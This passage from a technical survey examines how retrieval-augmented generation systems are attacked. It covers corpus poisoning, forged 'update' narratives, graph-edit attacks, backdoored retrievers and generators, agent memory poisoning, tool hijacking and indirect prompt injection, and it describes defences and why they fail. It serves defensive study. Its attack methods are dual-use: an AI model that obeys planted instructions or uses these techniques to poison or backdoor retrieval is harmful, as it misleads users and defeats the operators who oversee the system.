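# Retrieval-augmented generation under attack: can one design handle data poisoning, conflicting sources and prompt injection?

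## How retrieval-augmented generation works, and three ways its documents can mislead it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents when a question arrives, and a language model uses them to answer it. Without them, the model has only its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, which ends at a certain date and leaves out private files. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer search modes that use RAG, and companies use it to let staff ask questions about internal documents. But anyone who writes a document the system might fetch gains some influence over the answer. The document may contain a planted falsehood, an honest claim that conflicts with other sources, or a hidden instruction. A design that handles one of these problems may still fail on the others, and fixing one can make another worse.

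### From documents to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the technique its name and basic design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of up to 100 words and connected a search component to BART, a text-generating model with 400 million parameters. They could update the system's knowledge just by swapping in a newer index.

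Current systems follow much the same steps, the first of which happen before anyone asks a question. Ingestion software collects documents (web pages, manuals, emails) and reduces them to plain text. It then cuts the text into chunks, because a short passage isolates a fact better than a whole article does, though it may lose the sentence that qualifies the fact. A neural network called an encoder turns each chunk into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

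When a question comes in, the retriever embeds it too, scores the stored chunks against it and returns the closest matches. Many systems add a reranker, which rescores these matches with a more thorough comparison and keeps only the best. Ordinary code then assembles the prompt by pasting the developer's instructions, the question and the remaining chunks into one block of text. The generator, a language model, takes that block as input and writes the answer.

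Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, reduce the process to two formulas. The retrieval step is

R(q, D) = Top-k { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) : i = 1, …, N }

Here D is the corpus, the collection of N documents that the system can search; q is the question; E is the encoder; and σ is a measure of similarity between two embeddings, such as their dot product. Top-k stands for the k highest-scoring passages, often five or ten. The answer y is then

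y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

where F is the generator and P is the instruction prompt, for example an order to answer from the retrieved passages.

The retrieval formula selects passages by their resemblance to the question and has no term for truth, authorship or date. The generation formula treats the question, passages and instructions as three separate arguments, but the usual implementation joins them, so the model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's web page as one text. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) writes this input as i ⊕ q ⊕ p₁ ⊕ … ⊕ pₖ, where i is the instruction, q is the question, p₁ to pₖ are the passages, and ⊕ joins texts end to end.

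The original design kept the passages further apart. In one of their two versions, Lewis and colleagues ran the generator on the question with each passage separately and added up the resulting probabilities, weighting each by the passage's retrieval probability:

p(y | q) ≈ Σ p(z | q) · p(y | q, z), summed over the top-k passages z

A passage's weight limited how much it could influence the final answer, although a passage that matched the question very closely could take most of the weight. When all the passages share a prompt, that limit disappears, and a single passage can change how the generator interprets the others.

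The answer can depend on the model's parametric knowledge, which it learned in training, as well as on the passages. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer, so it must have used parametric knowledge. More elaborate architectures extend this basic pipeline by retrieving from graphs or letting the model run its own searches.

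### A false statement, a true disagreement, a command

Corpus poisoning means adding or altering documents so that the system retrieves them and gives a false or useless answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) identifies two conditions for a successful attack. The planted text must score high enough to enter the top-k for the chosen question, and it must lead the generator to the answer the attacker wants. In the paper's example, the question is who runs OpenAI, and the planted paragraph, written in the style of business news, reports that Tim Cook has taken the job. This false paragraph influences the answer as any other evidence would, without giving the model any instructions.

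Source conflict is disagreement between retrieved passages, or between them and the model's parametric knowledge, whatever its cause. Much of it does not come from an attack. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) sort disagreements among Google search results into types and define how a model should respond to each. Some sources only appear to disagree. For example, whether public transport is better than driving depends on the city, so the answer should combine the partial answers without presenting them as a debate. Other sources really do disagree, such as those on fasting for people with diabetes, and the answer should set out their positions neutrally. When pages give different counts of the countries that recognise same-sex marriage because some pages are old, the answer should use the most recent figure. When a page is wrong, the answer should disregard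 it.

These demands can conflict within a single question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Michael Jordan's year of birth. The retrieved documents contain 1963 (the basketball player), 1956 (a professor of the same name) and 1998 (a fabrication). The right answer gives 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, and omits 1998. A system built either to pick one answer or to report them all gets this wrong.

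Indirect prompt injection, or injection for short, is text in a retrieved document that the generator treats as an instruction rather than evidence. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*, arguing that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so that processing an untrusted page resembles running untrusted code. The instruction need not relate to the user's question. It could be to pass on private data, recommend a fraudulent site or stop giving useful answers.

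The three terms overlap because poisoning is an act, conflict is a relation between texts, and injection is a way the generator uses a text. A planted falsehood creates a source conflict when it appears beside an honest passage. An attacker can also use an injection to obtain one particular wrong answer. To compare with their own method, Zou and colleagues wrote an instruction to output the attacker's answer whenever a given question comes up. The distinction still matters to defenders, because a detector that looks for commands would miss the Tim Cook paragraph, and fact-checking can't catch a sentence that asserts no fact.

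### Ten passages on one question

In a hypothetical case that combines these problems, someone asks a RAG system for the maximum daily adult dose of a painkiller, and the retriever returns ten passages.

| Passages | Content | Origin | Right treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 4 grams | National guidelines and reference works | Give as the main answer |
| 6–7 | 3 grams | A specialist society that takes a more cautious view of the same trials | Report as a minority view, with its source |
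| 8–9 | 8 grams | Websites that an attacker set up | Leave out |
| 10 | No dose, but an order to ignore the other passages and send the reader to a named online pharmacy | A comment that an attacker posted under a genuine article | Do not obey |

A good answer puts the limit at 4 grams, adds that a specialist society advises 3, and mentions neither 8 grams nor the pharmacy.

Passages 6 to 9 are hard to handle. Two honest passages support 3 grams and two planted ones support 8, so any rule that only counts votes must treat the two figures alike. A majority rule drops both, and a rule that reports every position with two supporters prints both. The system needs something besides the count to separate them, which could be provenance (a record of who wrote a document and how it entered the corpus) or medical knowledge that the model already has. The reason for the dissent matters too. If the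 3-gram passages had come from a superseded edition of the main guideline, the system should follow the newer edition and need not mention the older figure.

Xiang and colleagues also consider the task tractable only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. Otherwise, they argue, even a human could not answer accurately from the passages alone. The painkiller case meets this condition, with five passages supporting the main answer and three from attackers.

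### What the attacker can do and know

The weakest assumption about the attacker is insert-only access, meaning the attacker can add documents to the corpus but cannot read or delete existing ones. Zou and colleagues mention ordinary ways to do this: editing Wikipedia, hosting a website and, for a company's private corpus, being an insider. They cite an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

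Attackers differ in how much they know about the components. A white-box attacker has the parameters of the retriever, the generator or both, which is realistic when a product relies on a publicly available model. A black-box attacker does not have them, but researchers define the term differently. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, a black-box attacker can send queries and observe the responses, while the black-box attacker of Zou and colleagues cannot query the retriever or the generator at all. The same success rate is therefore more worrying when the attacker cannot send queries. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also distinguish attackers who know the exact questions in advance from those who want to slant the answers to a whole family of future questions about a person, a topic or a claim.

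An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Xiang and colleagues assume an extreme version, in which the attacker knows the defence algorithm, the model's weights, the corpus and even the user's question. This attacker can give malicious passages any wording and any rank, but can use at most k′ of them. The attacker can add passages that push k′ honest ones out of the top-k, which the paper calls passage injection whether or not the added passages contain hidden instructions. In passage modification, the attacker rewrites k′ of the passages that the retriever originally returned. The evaluation concentrates on one malicious passage among ten, an easier case than the painkiller question, which has three.

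Such pessimism has a practical basis, since a defence may stop every attack its designers tried and still fail against the next one. Xiang and colleagues point out that stronger adaptive attacks have overturned many earlier claims of robustness in AI security.

### What the experiments measure

Accuracy is the share of questions a system answers correctly, and clean accuracy is its accuracy when there is no attack. Clean accuracy is rarely perfect. For example, Zou and colleagues' default system answered 70% to 83% of their target questions correctly before any attack, depending on the dataset.

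Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the result the attacker wanted. For n questions Q₁ to Qₙ and the attacker's chosen answers R₁ to Rₙ, the quantity that Zou and colleagues have their attacker maximise is

ASR = (1/n) · Σ 1[ answer to Qᵢ from the corpus D ∪ Γ = Rᵢ ]

where Γ is the set of planted texts and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In practice they record a match whenever the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the system's output. Their own manual checks gave similar rates for short factual questions. The rule suits source conflict less well: a careful reply that mentioned 8 grams in order to warn against it would count as a success for the attacker.

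A low ASR does not imply high accuracy. A system that never answers a question has an ASR of zero against planted falsehoods, but its accuracy is also zero. An ASR also covers only the attack that was tested, and a cleverer attack might have succeeded more often.

Certified accuracy avoids this dependence on the attack. It is the share of questions for which researchers can prove that the system answers correctly whatever a stated number of malicious passages contain. Xiang and colleagues define it through a bound τ for each question:

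score(r′, a) ≥ τ for every response r′ that any k′ malicious passages could produce

Here, a is the correct answer. On factual questions the score is 1 or 0, so averaging the proven values of τ over a dataset gives the certified accuracy. A value of 80% with k′ = 1 means 80% of the questions are guaranteed a correct answer no matter what one malicious passage contains. The guarantee does not cover more than k′ malicious passages.

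Xu and colleagues warn against ranking results by comparing an attack success rate (ASR) from one study with a certified accuracy from another, because the studies differ in their targets, attacker budgets and assumptions. Neither metric measures whether an answer handles honest disagreement between sources properly, so Cattan and colleagues assess whether the response fits the behaviour expected for the type of conflict.

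### What handling all three would require

A design handles all three problems if a single configuration, with the same retriever, filters, generator and settings throughout, passes tests on each of them. Testing a filter against poisoning in one experiment and a prompt for reporting disagreement in another is not enough, because the filter may delete the passages that disagree. The tests have to cover planted falsehoods, honest disagreement between sources and injections, preferably mixed in one set of passages as in the painkiller case, and they have to include an adaptive attacker. Accuracy when there is no attack also has to stay close to that of the undefended system, or most users would not accept the loss of accuracy.

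Xu and colleagues propose a related standard, which they call a surface-complete defence. It requires a control at every point where an attacker can act, and a test of each control against an attacker who knows all its non-secret details. Usefulness and delay must also be reported. Their standard is broader because it also covers the theft of private documents. But it requires a separate test of each control, which could miss one control undoing another, and it doesn't address honest disagreement between sources, which involves no attacker.

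A design that hasn't been through such a combined test is unproven, but that doesn't show it can't work. Showing that no design can succeed would require an argument that covers every possible design, including those nobody has built. The condition that honest passages must outnumber malicious ones is a limit of this general kind, but Xiang and colleagues derive it by assuming that the model's prior knowledge, the ranking and the timestamps are all unavailable or unreliable. The limit would not apply to a system with reliable information about where its passages came from.

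## The main architectures and the weakness each one adds

A RAG system's architecture affects how much it can record about the origin of its evidence. The basic pipeline passes chunks to the generator unchanged, so developers can label each one with its source. Most later designs add a component that processes the documents first and passes on its own output, which may be a graph, a relevance score or a stored memory. These additions help with harder questions, and some stop attacks that work on the basic pipeline. But attackers can also write text aimed at the new component, and the rest of the system relies on its output.

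*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the development from the 2020 design to graph-based, multimodal and agentic systems. Most systems now combine embedding search with keyword search. This alone probably does little against poisoning, because a planted passage that repeats the question's wording scores well on both. The same architecture can run in the cloud, on a phone or across several organisations. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) warns that on-device and shared systems have less capacity for monitoring.

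### Training the model and the retriever together

Lewis and colleagues (2020) trained their system's question encoder and answer generator together but kept the document encoder fixed to avoid recomputing the index. The generator relies on the retriever's ranking, which depends on the corpus. Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG exploits this dependence by planting passages in the corpus. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran that attack on an ordinary RAG system, which then answered between 69.5% and 97.4% of the targeted questions wrong, depending on the dataset.

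REALM, which Guu and colleagues at Google also published in 2020, brings retrieval into the model's initial training. The model learns to predict words hidden from a sentence, using the rest of the sentence and Wikipedia passages fetched by the retriever. Training also adjusts the retriever to rank passages higher if they improved the prediction, so nobody has to label passages as relevant. The stored embeddings go out of date as the encoder changes, so the system has to recompute them at intervals.

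RETRO, published by Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind in 2021, keeps the retriever fixed and trains the generator to use it. It cuts text into chunks of 64 tokens (whole words or pieces of words) and looks up similar chunks in a database of up to 2 trillion tokens. These chunks enter the model's inner layers through a separate channel instead of joining the prompt, which might make it harder for a retrieved sentence to pass as a user's command. But the separation does not protect against false statements, because training rewards the model for using whatever the retrieved chunks contain.

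A trained retrieval component can also contain a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a trigger, such as a rare phrase. Tran and colleagues describe the best-known example for retrievers, TrojanRAG, in which the attacker trains the retriever so that questions with the trigger fetch passages the attacker controls. A company that downloads this retriever and tests it on ordinary questions would see nothing wrong.

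PoisonedRAG tailors the planted text to an uncompromised retriever, whereas TrojanRAG alters the retriever itself so that it returns the planted text. The passage then no longer has to resemble the question, so a filter that looks for suspiciously close matches could miss it. The attacker's passages still have to be in the corpus, so controlling who may add documents would help.

Tran and colleagues list related attacks on other components. BiasRAG poisons the question encoder during its initial training so that it associates trigger questions with a demographic group and biased material about it. BALD fine-tunes the generator so that a trigger inside a retrieved passage causes unsafe behaviour. The survey also cites a backdoored system by Peng and colleagues (2025) that leaked chosen retrieved documents in up to 94% of attempts when the prompt contained the trigger. All these attacks require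 access to training, a much stronger assumption than the ability to edit a web page.

### How GraphRAG turns documents into a graph

The basic pipeline copes badly with questions that need facts from several documents, because no single chunk resembles the whole question. GraphRAG, which Edge and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2024, builds a knowledge graph from the corpus before any question arrives. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, write the construction as a series of functions:

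Gᵢ = extract(cᵢ), for each chunk cᵢ

G = G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ … ∪ Gₘ

{C₁, …, Cₖ} = communities(G)

Sⱼ = summary(Cⱼ), for each community Cⱼ

In the extraction step, a language model reduces each chunk to a small graph of entities, such as people or drugs, and the relations between them. The software matches different mentions of the same entity, merges the small graphs into one graph G, and divides G into closely connected groups called communities. A language model then summarizes each community.

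For a question x about particular entities, Liang and colleagues describe the material that reaches the generator as

z = (V(x), R(x), S(x), T(x))

where V(x) holds the relevant entities, R(x) their relations, S(x) the community summaries and T(x) some of the original text chunks. The system picks entities whose descriptions resemble the question. Relations that connect two selected entities rank above those that involve only one, and within each group the ranking favours entities with many connections. A community ranks higher the more selected entities it contains.

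The generator therefore relies mostly on what an earlier language model extracted. This gives some accidental protection against poisoning. Liang and colleagues tested about 300 questions from each of four datasets. They ran the graph systems with GPT-4o-mini, planted five short texts per question, and counted any wrong answer as a success for the attacker.

| Dataset | PoisonedRAG on ordinary RAG | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | GRAGPoison on GraphRAG |
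|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (general knowledge) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

There are two proposed explanations for PoisonedRAG's weaker results on GraphRAG. The model that extracts information for the graph may leave out the false claim, especially when the same context also contains the true one. If the claim does enter the graph, it is usually attached to a new entity with few connections, which ranks low. The protection is partial, since more than half of the targeted questions still got a wrong answer.

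Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, found a larger effect on other data, where the success of ordinary poisoning fell by up to 80%. They also argue that a plain injection cannot enter the graph, because an order to ignore earlier instructions contains no meaningful entities or relations to extract. That would be an advantage over the basic pipeline, but the argument covers only the graph. GraphRAG can also give the generator original text chunks, which would still contain the instruction.

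Extraction may also discard honest disagreement. Liang and colleagues suggest that the extracting model tends to favor coherent information over conflicting statements. In the painkiller case, that tendency could remove the specialist society's 3-gram limit along with the attacker's 8 grams. If both figures survived in one merged description of the drug, the generator might be unable to tell who recommended which.

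### False relations and forged updates

GRAGPoison, an attack that Liang and colleagues designed for GraphRAG, targets relations that several questions share. For example, questions about how to detect a piece of malware and how to stop it both depend on the technique the malware uses, so if the graph contains the wrong technique, both answers will be wrong. The attacker doesn't see the corpus or the graph, so they use a language model to infer the likely relations from the questions alone. They then repeatedly pick the relation that covers the most remaining questions.

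For each chosen relation, the attacker plants text that links the original entity to a false one. The attacker also plants text that connects the false entity to several supporting entities, which raises its rank. In a version of the test where the attacker knew the graph, adding three supporting relations improved the success rate by 40% to 60% over adding none. Each false relation affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average. The overall success rates of 75.8% to 96.4% are close to those of PoisonedRAG on ordinary RAG, so most of the graph's protection disappears once the attacker adapts to it.

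A false relation that merely contradicted the true one might alert the system to the inconsistency. GRAGPoison therefore presents the false relation as an update, with a date and a reason for the change. KEPo relies on the same trick. Chen and colleagues explain why it should work in terms of conditional perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text Y is after a text X:

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

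Here p(Y | X) is the probability that a language model assigns to Y after X, and |Y| is the number of tokens in Y. A bare contradiction of a known fact has a low probability and so a high perplexity. KEPo inserts a story that leads step by step from the true fact to the false one, and dates the false one to the day of the attack. After that story, the model assigns the false fact a probability close to 1.

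In a made-up example, a false claim of 20 tokens with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ has a perplexity of 10. If a 20-token story with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ comes first and raises the claim's probability to nearly 1, the perplexity over all 40 tokens is about 2.5. The derivation assumes that the story is more probable than the bare claim. It also assumes that text with low perplexity will blend into the graph, which is plausible but a separate claim.

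Forged updates are a problem for any system that tries to handle honest disagreement. When sources differ because some are old, Cattan and colleagues expect the system to use the most recent figure. A system that follows this rule and takes each document's date from the document itself will adopt the forged figure. It needs to get dates from a source the attacker can't edit, such as a publisher's register.

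### Small edits and inserted facts

An attacker may not need to add any documents. Wen and colleagues changed a few words in existing ones, as someone might edit a Wikipedia page. Their targeted attack looks for a community where the entity in question is central and the summary is short:

V = (1 + Dₑ)(1 + Cₑ) / log(1 + TLen)

Dₑ is the number of connections the entity has in the community, Cₑ measures how often it lies on the shortest path between other entities, and TLen is the length of the summary. A high score means a small edit should have a large effect. A language model then rewrites the most influential chunks near that entity while keeping them natural-sounding.

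Across three documents, the attack changed 91.3% of answers as intended, compared with 70.4% for PoisonedRAG on the same system. Rewriting one chunk was enough for 55.8% of answers, and rewriting three was enough for 91.2%. In *The Little Prince*, which has 94,496 words, the smallest successful edit changed 48 words and the average edit changed 155. The setup somewhat favors the attacker, because computing the score requires a finished graph and the attacker has no access to the system's graph under the threat model. The attacker would have to build a copy from the public text.

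Another version of the attack doesn't target a particular question. It makes pronouns and names slightly vaguer so that the software fails to recognise two mentions as the same entity, and the graph breaks into fragments. Changing 60 of the 134,072 words in a long Wikipedia article cut accuracy from 95% to 50% on GraphRAG. On LightRAG, a lighter design that also combines a graph with text chunks, accuracy fell from 90% to 45%. Replacing words with synonyms reduced accuracy only to 85% on both. Wen and colleagues used only 20 to 30 questions per document, so one answer shifts accuracy by three to five points, but the 45-point drops are far too large to be an accident of a few questions.

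Some systems start from an existing knowledge graph such as Wikidata, which stores facts as triples of two entities and a relation. In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked four such systems on questions about Freebase, an older public graph. The attacker could add triples but not delete any, and could use only entities and relations already in the graph. For each question, a language model proposed five plausible wrong answers. The attacker then added triples to complete a chain of relations from the question's subject to each wrong answer.

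The attack added at most 20 triples per question to an existing average of about 4,200. The systems retrieved at least one of the added triples for over 90% of the questions. RoG, which plans a chain of relations and then follows it through the graph, was affected most. On the WebQSP dataset, its F1 score, which combines the correctness and completeness of the answers, fell from 70.3 to 38.1. The share of questions it answered exactly right fell from 45.8% to 8.9%.

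### A case where the graph was harder to poison

The most cautious evidence on graph attacks comes from a master's thesis by He (2026), *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*. The thesis tested LightRAG on UK building guidance with 150 questions about required values such as stair widths. Its hypotheses and success criteria were set before the first attack. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value, omitted every correct value and was not a refusal.

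Planted text passages succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions (22%), while an attack on shared relations modelled on GRAGPoison succeeded on 22 (14.7%). This contradicts the thesis's prediction that the graph would be easier to attack. Both rates are far below those reported by Liang and colleagues, which suggests that the stricter scoring, the subject matter or the model accounts for much of the gap. Results from one system can't show which layer is weaker in general, but they are evidence against treating GRAGPoison's success rates as typical of every graph-based system.

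The thesis also found that text could bypass one of its defences through the graph, a weakness that would not be visible from success rates alone. The defence withheld text chunks from any document missing from an approved list, and it barely reduced accuracy in the configuration tested. In a follow-up test with a genuine amendment that was missing from the list, however, the wording still reached the prompt in 14 of 16 measurable cases, through the graph's descriptions of entities and relations. Those descriptions did not record which document they came from, and planted text reached the prompt the same way. A graph can therefore undo a provenance filter that would have worked on the basic pipeline.

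Forged updates caused a different kind of error. When invented amendment notices were planted, all 18 answers in that test repeated them. Many of those answers also gave the correct value, so they were scored as correct, but a builder who read one would see the right number beside a false notice that it had changed.

### Designs that judge or repeat retrieval

Three well-known designs try to improve retrieval by evaluating its results or running it more than once. Self-RAG (Asai et al., 2023) trains the generator to produce special markers along with its text. The markers record whether to retrieve anything, whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence just written, and how useful the answer is. The system drafts a continuation from each passage separately and uses the markers to choose among the drafts.

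Corrective RAG (Yan and colleagues, 2024) puts a small separate model between the retriever and the generator to score each passage for relevance. If at least one passage scores well, the system strips out the irrelevant parts and passes the rest to the generator. If all the passages score badly, it discards them and searches the web. For scores in between, it uses both the retrieved passages and web results.

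IRCoT (Trivedi et al., 2023) alternates between reasoning and retrieval. The model writes one sentence of reasoning from the passages it has, and the system uses that sentence as the next search query. The cycle repeats until the model reaches an answer or a step limit. This lets the system look for facts that the question only implies, such as the birthplace of a director whose name it has just found.

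These designs were built to catch irrelevant passages and missing facts, but a well-written planted passage matches the question and fully supports the false answer. Self-RAG's markers could all be positive for such a passage. Corrective RAG's evaluator could score it above a genuine passage that answers the question less directly. Its fallback to the web could also replace a controlled corpus with one that anyone can edit. In IRCoT, a false statement in the first round can become the search query for the second, so a planted passage can influence which documents the system retrieves next.

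### When the checker relies on the same text

A checker adds protection to the extent that its mistakes differ from the generator's. Suppose a planted passage misleads the generator and the checker each 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the falsehood gets past both in 36% of cases. If the same features of the text mislead both, it can get past both in close to 60% of cases, almost as often as with no checker.

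Tran and colleagues cite two findings that suggest the errors often coincide. Chang and colleagues found that language models give more weight to evidence that forms a coherent chain towards an answer, which makes well-organised misinformation more persuasive. Tan and colleagues found that when retrieved text conflicts with model-generated text, models often favour the generated text even if the retrieved text is right. A checker that compares a fluent false draft with an accurate passage could also favour the draft.

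Language models also did poorly when tested directly as detectors. Wen and colleagues showed a model examples of clean and poisoned chunks and asked it to classify new ones. It caught 12% of the chunks changed in their targeted attack and 10% of those changed to fragment the graph. Most of these edits looked like ordinary prose, and the detector had nothing outside the text to compare them with. Liang and colleagues report that GRAGPoison also remained effective when the system drew on its language model's built-in knowledge or checked the model's chain of reasoning for consistency.

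Zhao and colleagues found that a system called GCR held up better under attack than RoG. GCR's F1 score on WebQSP fell by 10%, while RoG's fell by 46%. RoG uses a model trained on the knowledge graph throughout. GCR uses such a model only to propose candidate answers, and a separate general-purpose model makes the final choice. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this division of work may explain the difference, since the general-purpose model can reject a wrong candidate that conflicts with what it learned in training.

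That explanation is plausible, but the comparison has weaknesses. The attack generated its chains of relations with the same model that RoG uses, which probably made RoG an easier target than the others. G-retriever, which doesn't use the two-model arrangement, lost only 12%, although it was less accurate to begin with. The questions were about films and countries, which a general-purpose model is likely to know about from its training. If the questions were about a company's internal price list, the second model would have no knowledge of its own to compare with the planted text.

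The checker in He's thesis compared each sentence of the answer with the evidence it cited and classified the relation as support, contradiction or neither. Every configuration with this checker refused between 69% and 80% of the poisoned questions, but in the main experiment the checker never reported a contradiction. Attack success fell because the system refused to give answers that the checker could not confirm. The checker often could not confirm correct answers either, which lowered accuracy on clean data by up to 74 points.

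The model's confidence was no better as a warning. Under poisoning, accuracy among the questions it answered fell by 21.6 points, while the share of strongly worded answers fell by only 4.3 points. A useful check therefore needs information that the planted text cannot influence. Parametric knowledge sometimes provides this for well-known facts, and a trusted register of documents could provide it for other facts.

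### Images with misleading captions

Multimodal RAG retrieves images as well as text. Mu and colleagues describe two ways to build it. The system can embed images directly, or it can first convert them to text with software that recognises their contents and then use the ordinary pipeline. For each question, the retriever finds matching image-text pairs, a reranker may reorder them, and a model that accepts both images and text produces the answer.

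Multimodal retrieval adds a link between an image and its text, and the generator has to rely on that link being correct. A genuine photograph of a medicine box may have a caption that gives a false dose. Checking the image alone would not reveal the error, and the caption might look ordinary on its own. Converting images to text does not solve this problem, because false text printed in a picture becomes a false passage.

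MM-PoisonRAG and Poisoned-MRAG both attack the corpus of a multimodal RAG system. Tran and colleagues explain that poisoned image-text pairs can distort retrieval and then mislead the generator. The attack is stronger when the attacker has the models' parameters and can adjust the image and text together. Xu and colleagues classify both as pre-retrieval attacks, like PoisonedRAG. They place Medusa, which alters the image a user submits as a query, at the retrieval stage. A filter for text passages would not check images in the corpus or the query.

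### Agents that write their own memory

In agentic RAG, a language model decides what to do next at each step. It may search again, run a tool such as a calculator or an email program, save something to memory, or finish. Tran and colleagues describe the loop with three main equations:

zₜ = R(x, yₜ; D, Mₜ, T)

(yₜ₊₁, aₜ, mₜ) = F(x, yₜ, zₜ, oₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, mₜ)

At step t, the retriever R uses the task x and the agent's current state yₜ to search the corpus D, the memory Mₜ and the list of tools T. The language model F combines the results zₜ with the latest tool output oₜ to produce a new state, an action aₜ and a note mₜ. The function U adds the note to memory, and a separate rule decides whether the agent continues or stops.

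The new risk is that text planted in zₜ or oₜ can influence the note mₜ. The note becomes part of the memory, and the retriever can return it at any later step. In the basic pipeline, a planted passage affects only the questions that retrieve it. With a memory, its influence can continue after someone deletes the original document, because the agent's note remains in the memory.

AgentPoison plants records in an agent's memory or knowledge base. The attacker uses the parameters of the retriever and the generator to find a trigger phrase and matching records. When an instruction contains the trigger, the agent retrieves harmful examples of how to act and follows them. Without the trigger, the agent behaves mostly as before, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the problem, as with TrojanRAG. Unlike TrojanRAG, AgentPoison leaves the retriever unchanged.

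In the MINJA attack, the attacker only sends queries, as any user can, and the agent itself writes the harmful records to its memory. This undermines a defence that controls who may add documents, because any user can influence what the agent stores. A provenance record would have to include the user and the evidence behind every note.

Memory could also erase honest disagreement between sources. If the agent looks up the painkiller and saves a note that the limit is 4 grams, a later search may return the note without the specialist society's advice or any of the sources. The next answer would then omit the minority view, even though nobody had attacked the system.

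Tools give attackers another way in. In an attack called ToolHijacker, the attacker writes a malicious tool description that makes the agent retrieve and choose the attacker's tool. Tran and colleagues compare this to corpus poisoning, except that the attacker plants a capability instead of evidence. The harm can go beyond a wrong answer, because an agent with a compromised tool or memory may send a message or change a file.

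### Searching the live web

A system with live web search often first rewrites the question as one or more search queries. A search engine returns a list of pages, and software opens some of them and extracts their text. The generator answers from the extracts, and an agent may use them to plan another search. The search engine and extraction software replace the private index.

The system relies on a ranking that its developers may not control and on pages that can change between questions. Anyone can publish a page. The search engine's ranking may keep out some obscure pages, but probably not a comment under a genuine article, as in the painkiller case. Developers can't check the corpus in advance, because most of it is outside their control and some of it may not exist yet.

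Extraction creates a further gap between what a person sees and what the model receives. Tran and colleagues cite an attack by Johnson and colleagues (2025) that redirected a web agent through instructions in a page's content or in the description that browsers provide for accessibility software. A person viewing the page might never notice these instructions. In the RAG Paradox, another attack in the survey, attackers learn a retriever's preferences from a live system's results and use them to construct natural-looking false documents.

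Web search can find newer sources and a wider range of positions than a small private corpus, which helps when sources honestly disagree. It also gives each extract a web address, which is a start towards establishing provenance. But the address identifies the site, not the author, and a comment under a genuine article has the same address as the article.

### The designs side by side

The rates below come from different tasks and scoring rules, so they show what attackers have achieved against each design but can't be used to rank the designs by safety.

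| Family | Added component | New weakness | Attack result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2020 design | Retriever and searchable index | Planted text that resembles the question enters the top-k | PoisonedRAG caused wrong answers on 69.5–97.4% of targets in the tests by Liang and colleagues |
| Training with retrieval (REALM, RETRO) | Retriever or generator adjusted during training | A backdoor that ordinary questions do not reveal | TrojanRAG made trigger questions fetch the attacker's passages |
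| Judging or repeating retrieval (Self-RAG, Corrective RAG, IRCoT) | Relevance checks or repeated searches | The check relies on the planted text, which can also shape the next search | In a related design, He's citation checker refused 69–80% of poisoned questions and never reported a contradiction |
| GraphRAG and LightRAG | Graph that a language model extracts from documents | One false relation affects several questions, and provenance can disappear | GRAGPoison reached 75.8–96.4%; a similar attack reached 14.7% in He's thesis |
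| Existing knowledge graphs | Stored triples and chains of relations | A few new triples complete a false chain | RoG's F1 fell from 70.3 to 38.1 and GCR's from 71.1 to 63.9, as Zhao and colleagues found |
| Multimodal RAG | Pairs of images and text | A genuine image can carry a false caption | MM-PoisonRAG and Poisoned-MRAG misled answers with poisoned pairs |
| Agentic RAG with memory | Memory that the agent writes itself | Planted content persists and affects later tasks | AgentPoison made a trigger retrieve harmful examples; MINJA planted records through queries alone |
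| Live web search | Search engine and page extraction | Anyone can publish, and extracted text may be invisible to readers | Instructions in web pages redirected an agent in the attack by Johnson and colleagues |

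## Experiments that plant false passages

Most evidence about corpus poisoning comes from experiments in which researchers choose some questions, add false passages about them to a public document collection, and count how often the system repeats the false answer. Later experiments follow the design of PoisonedRAG, the 2024 attack by Zou and colleagues, and reuse its datasets and sometimes its exact questions. Most drop one of its assumptions, for example that the attacker can plant several passages per question, knows the question in advance, or wants the system to give one particular short answer.

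### The two halves of a planted passage

PoisonedRAG's two conditions, reaching the top-k and producing the attacker's answer, can pull against each other. A passage that only repeats the question scores very high with the retriever but gives the generator no false answer to repeat. Zou and colleagues therefore build each passage P from two parts:

P = S ⊕ I

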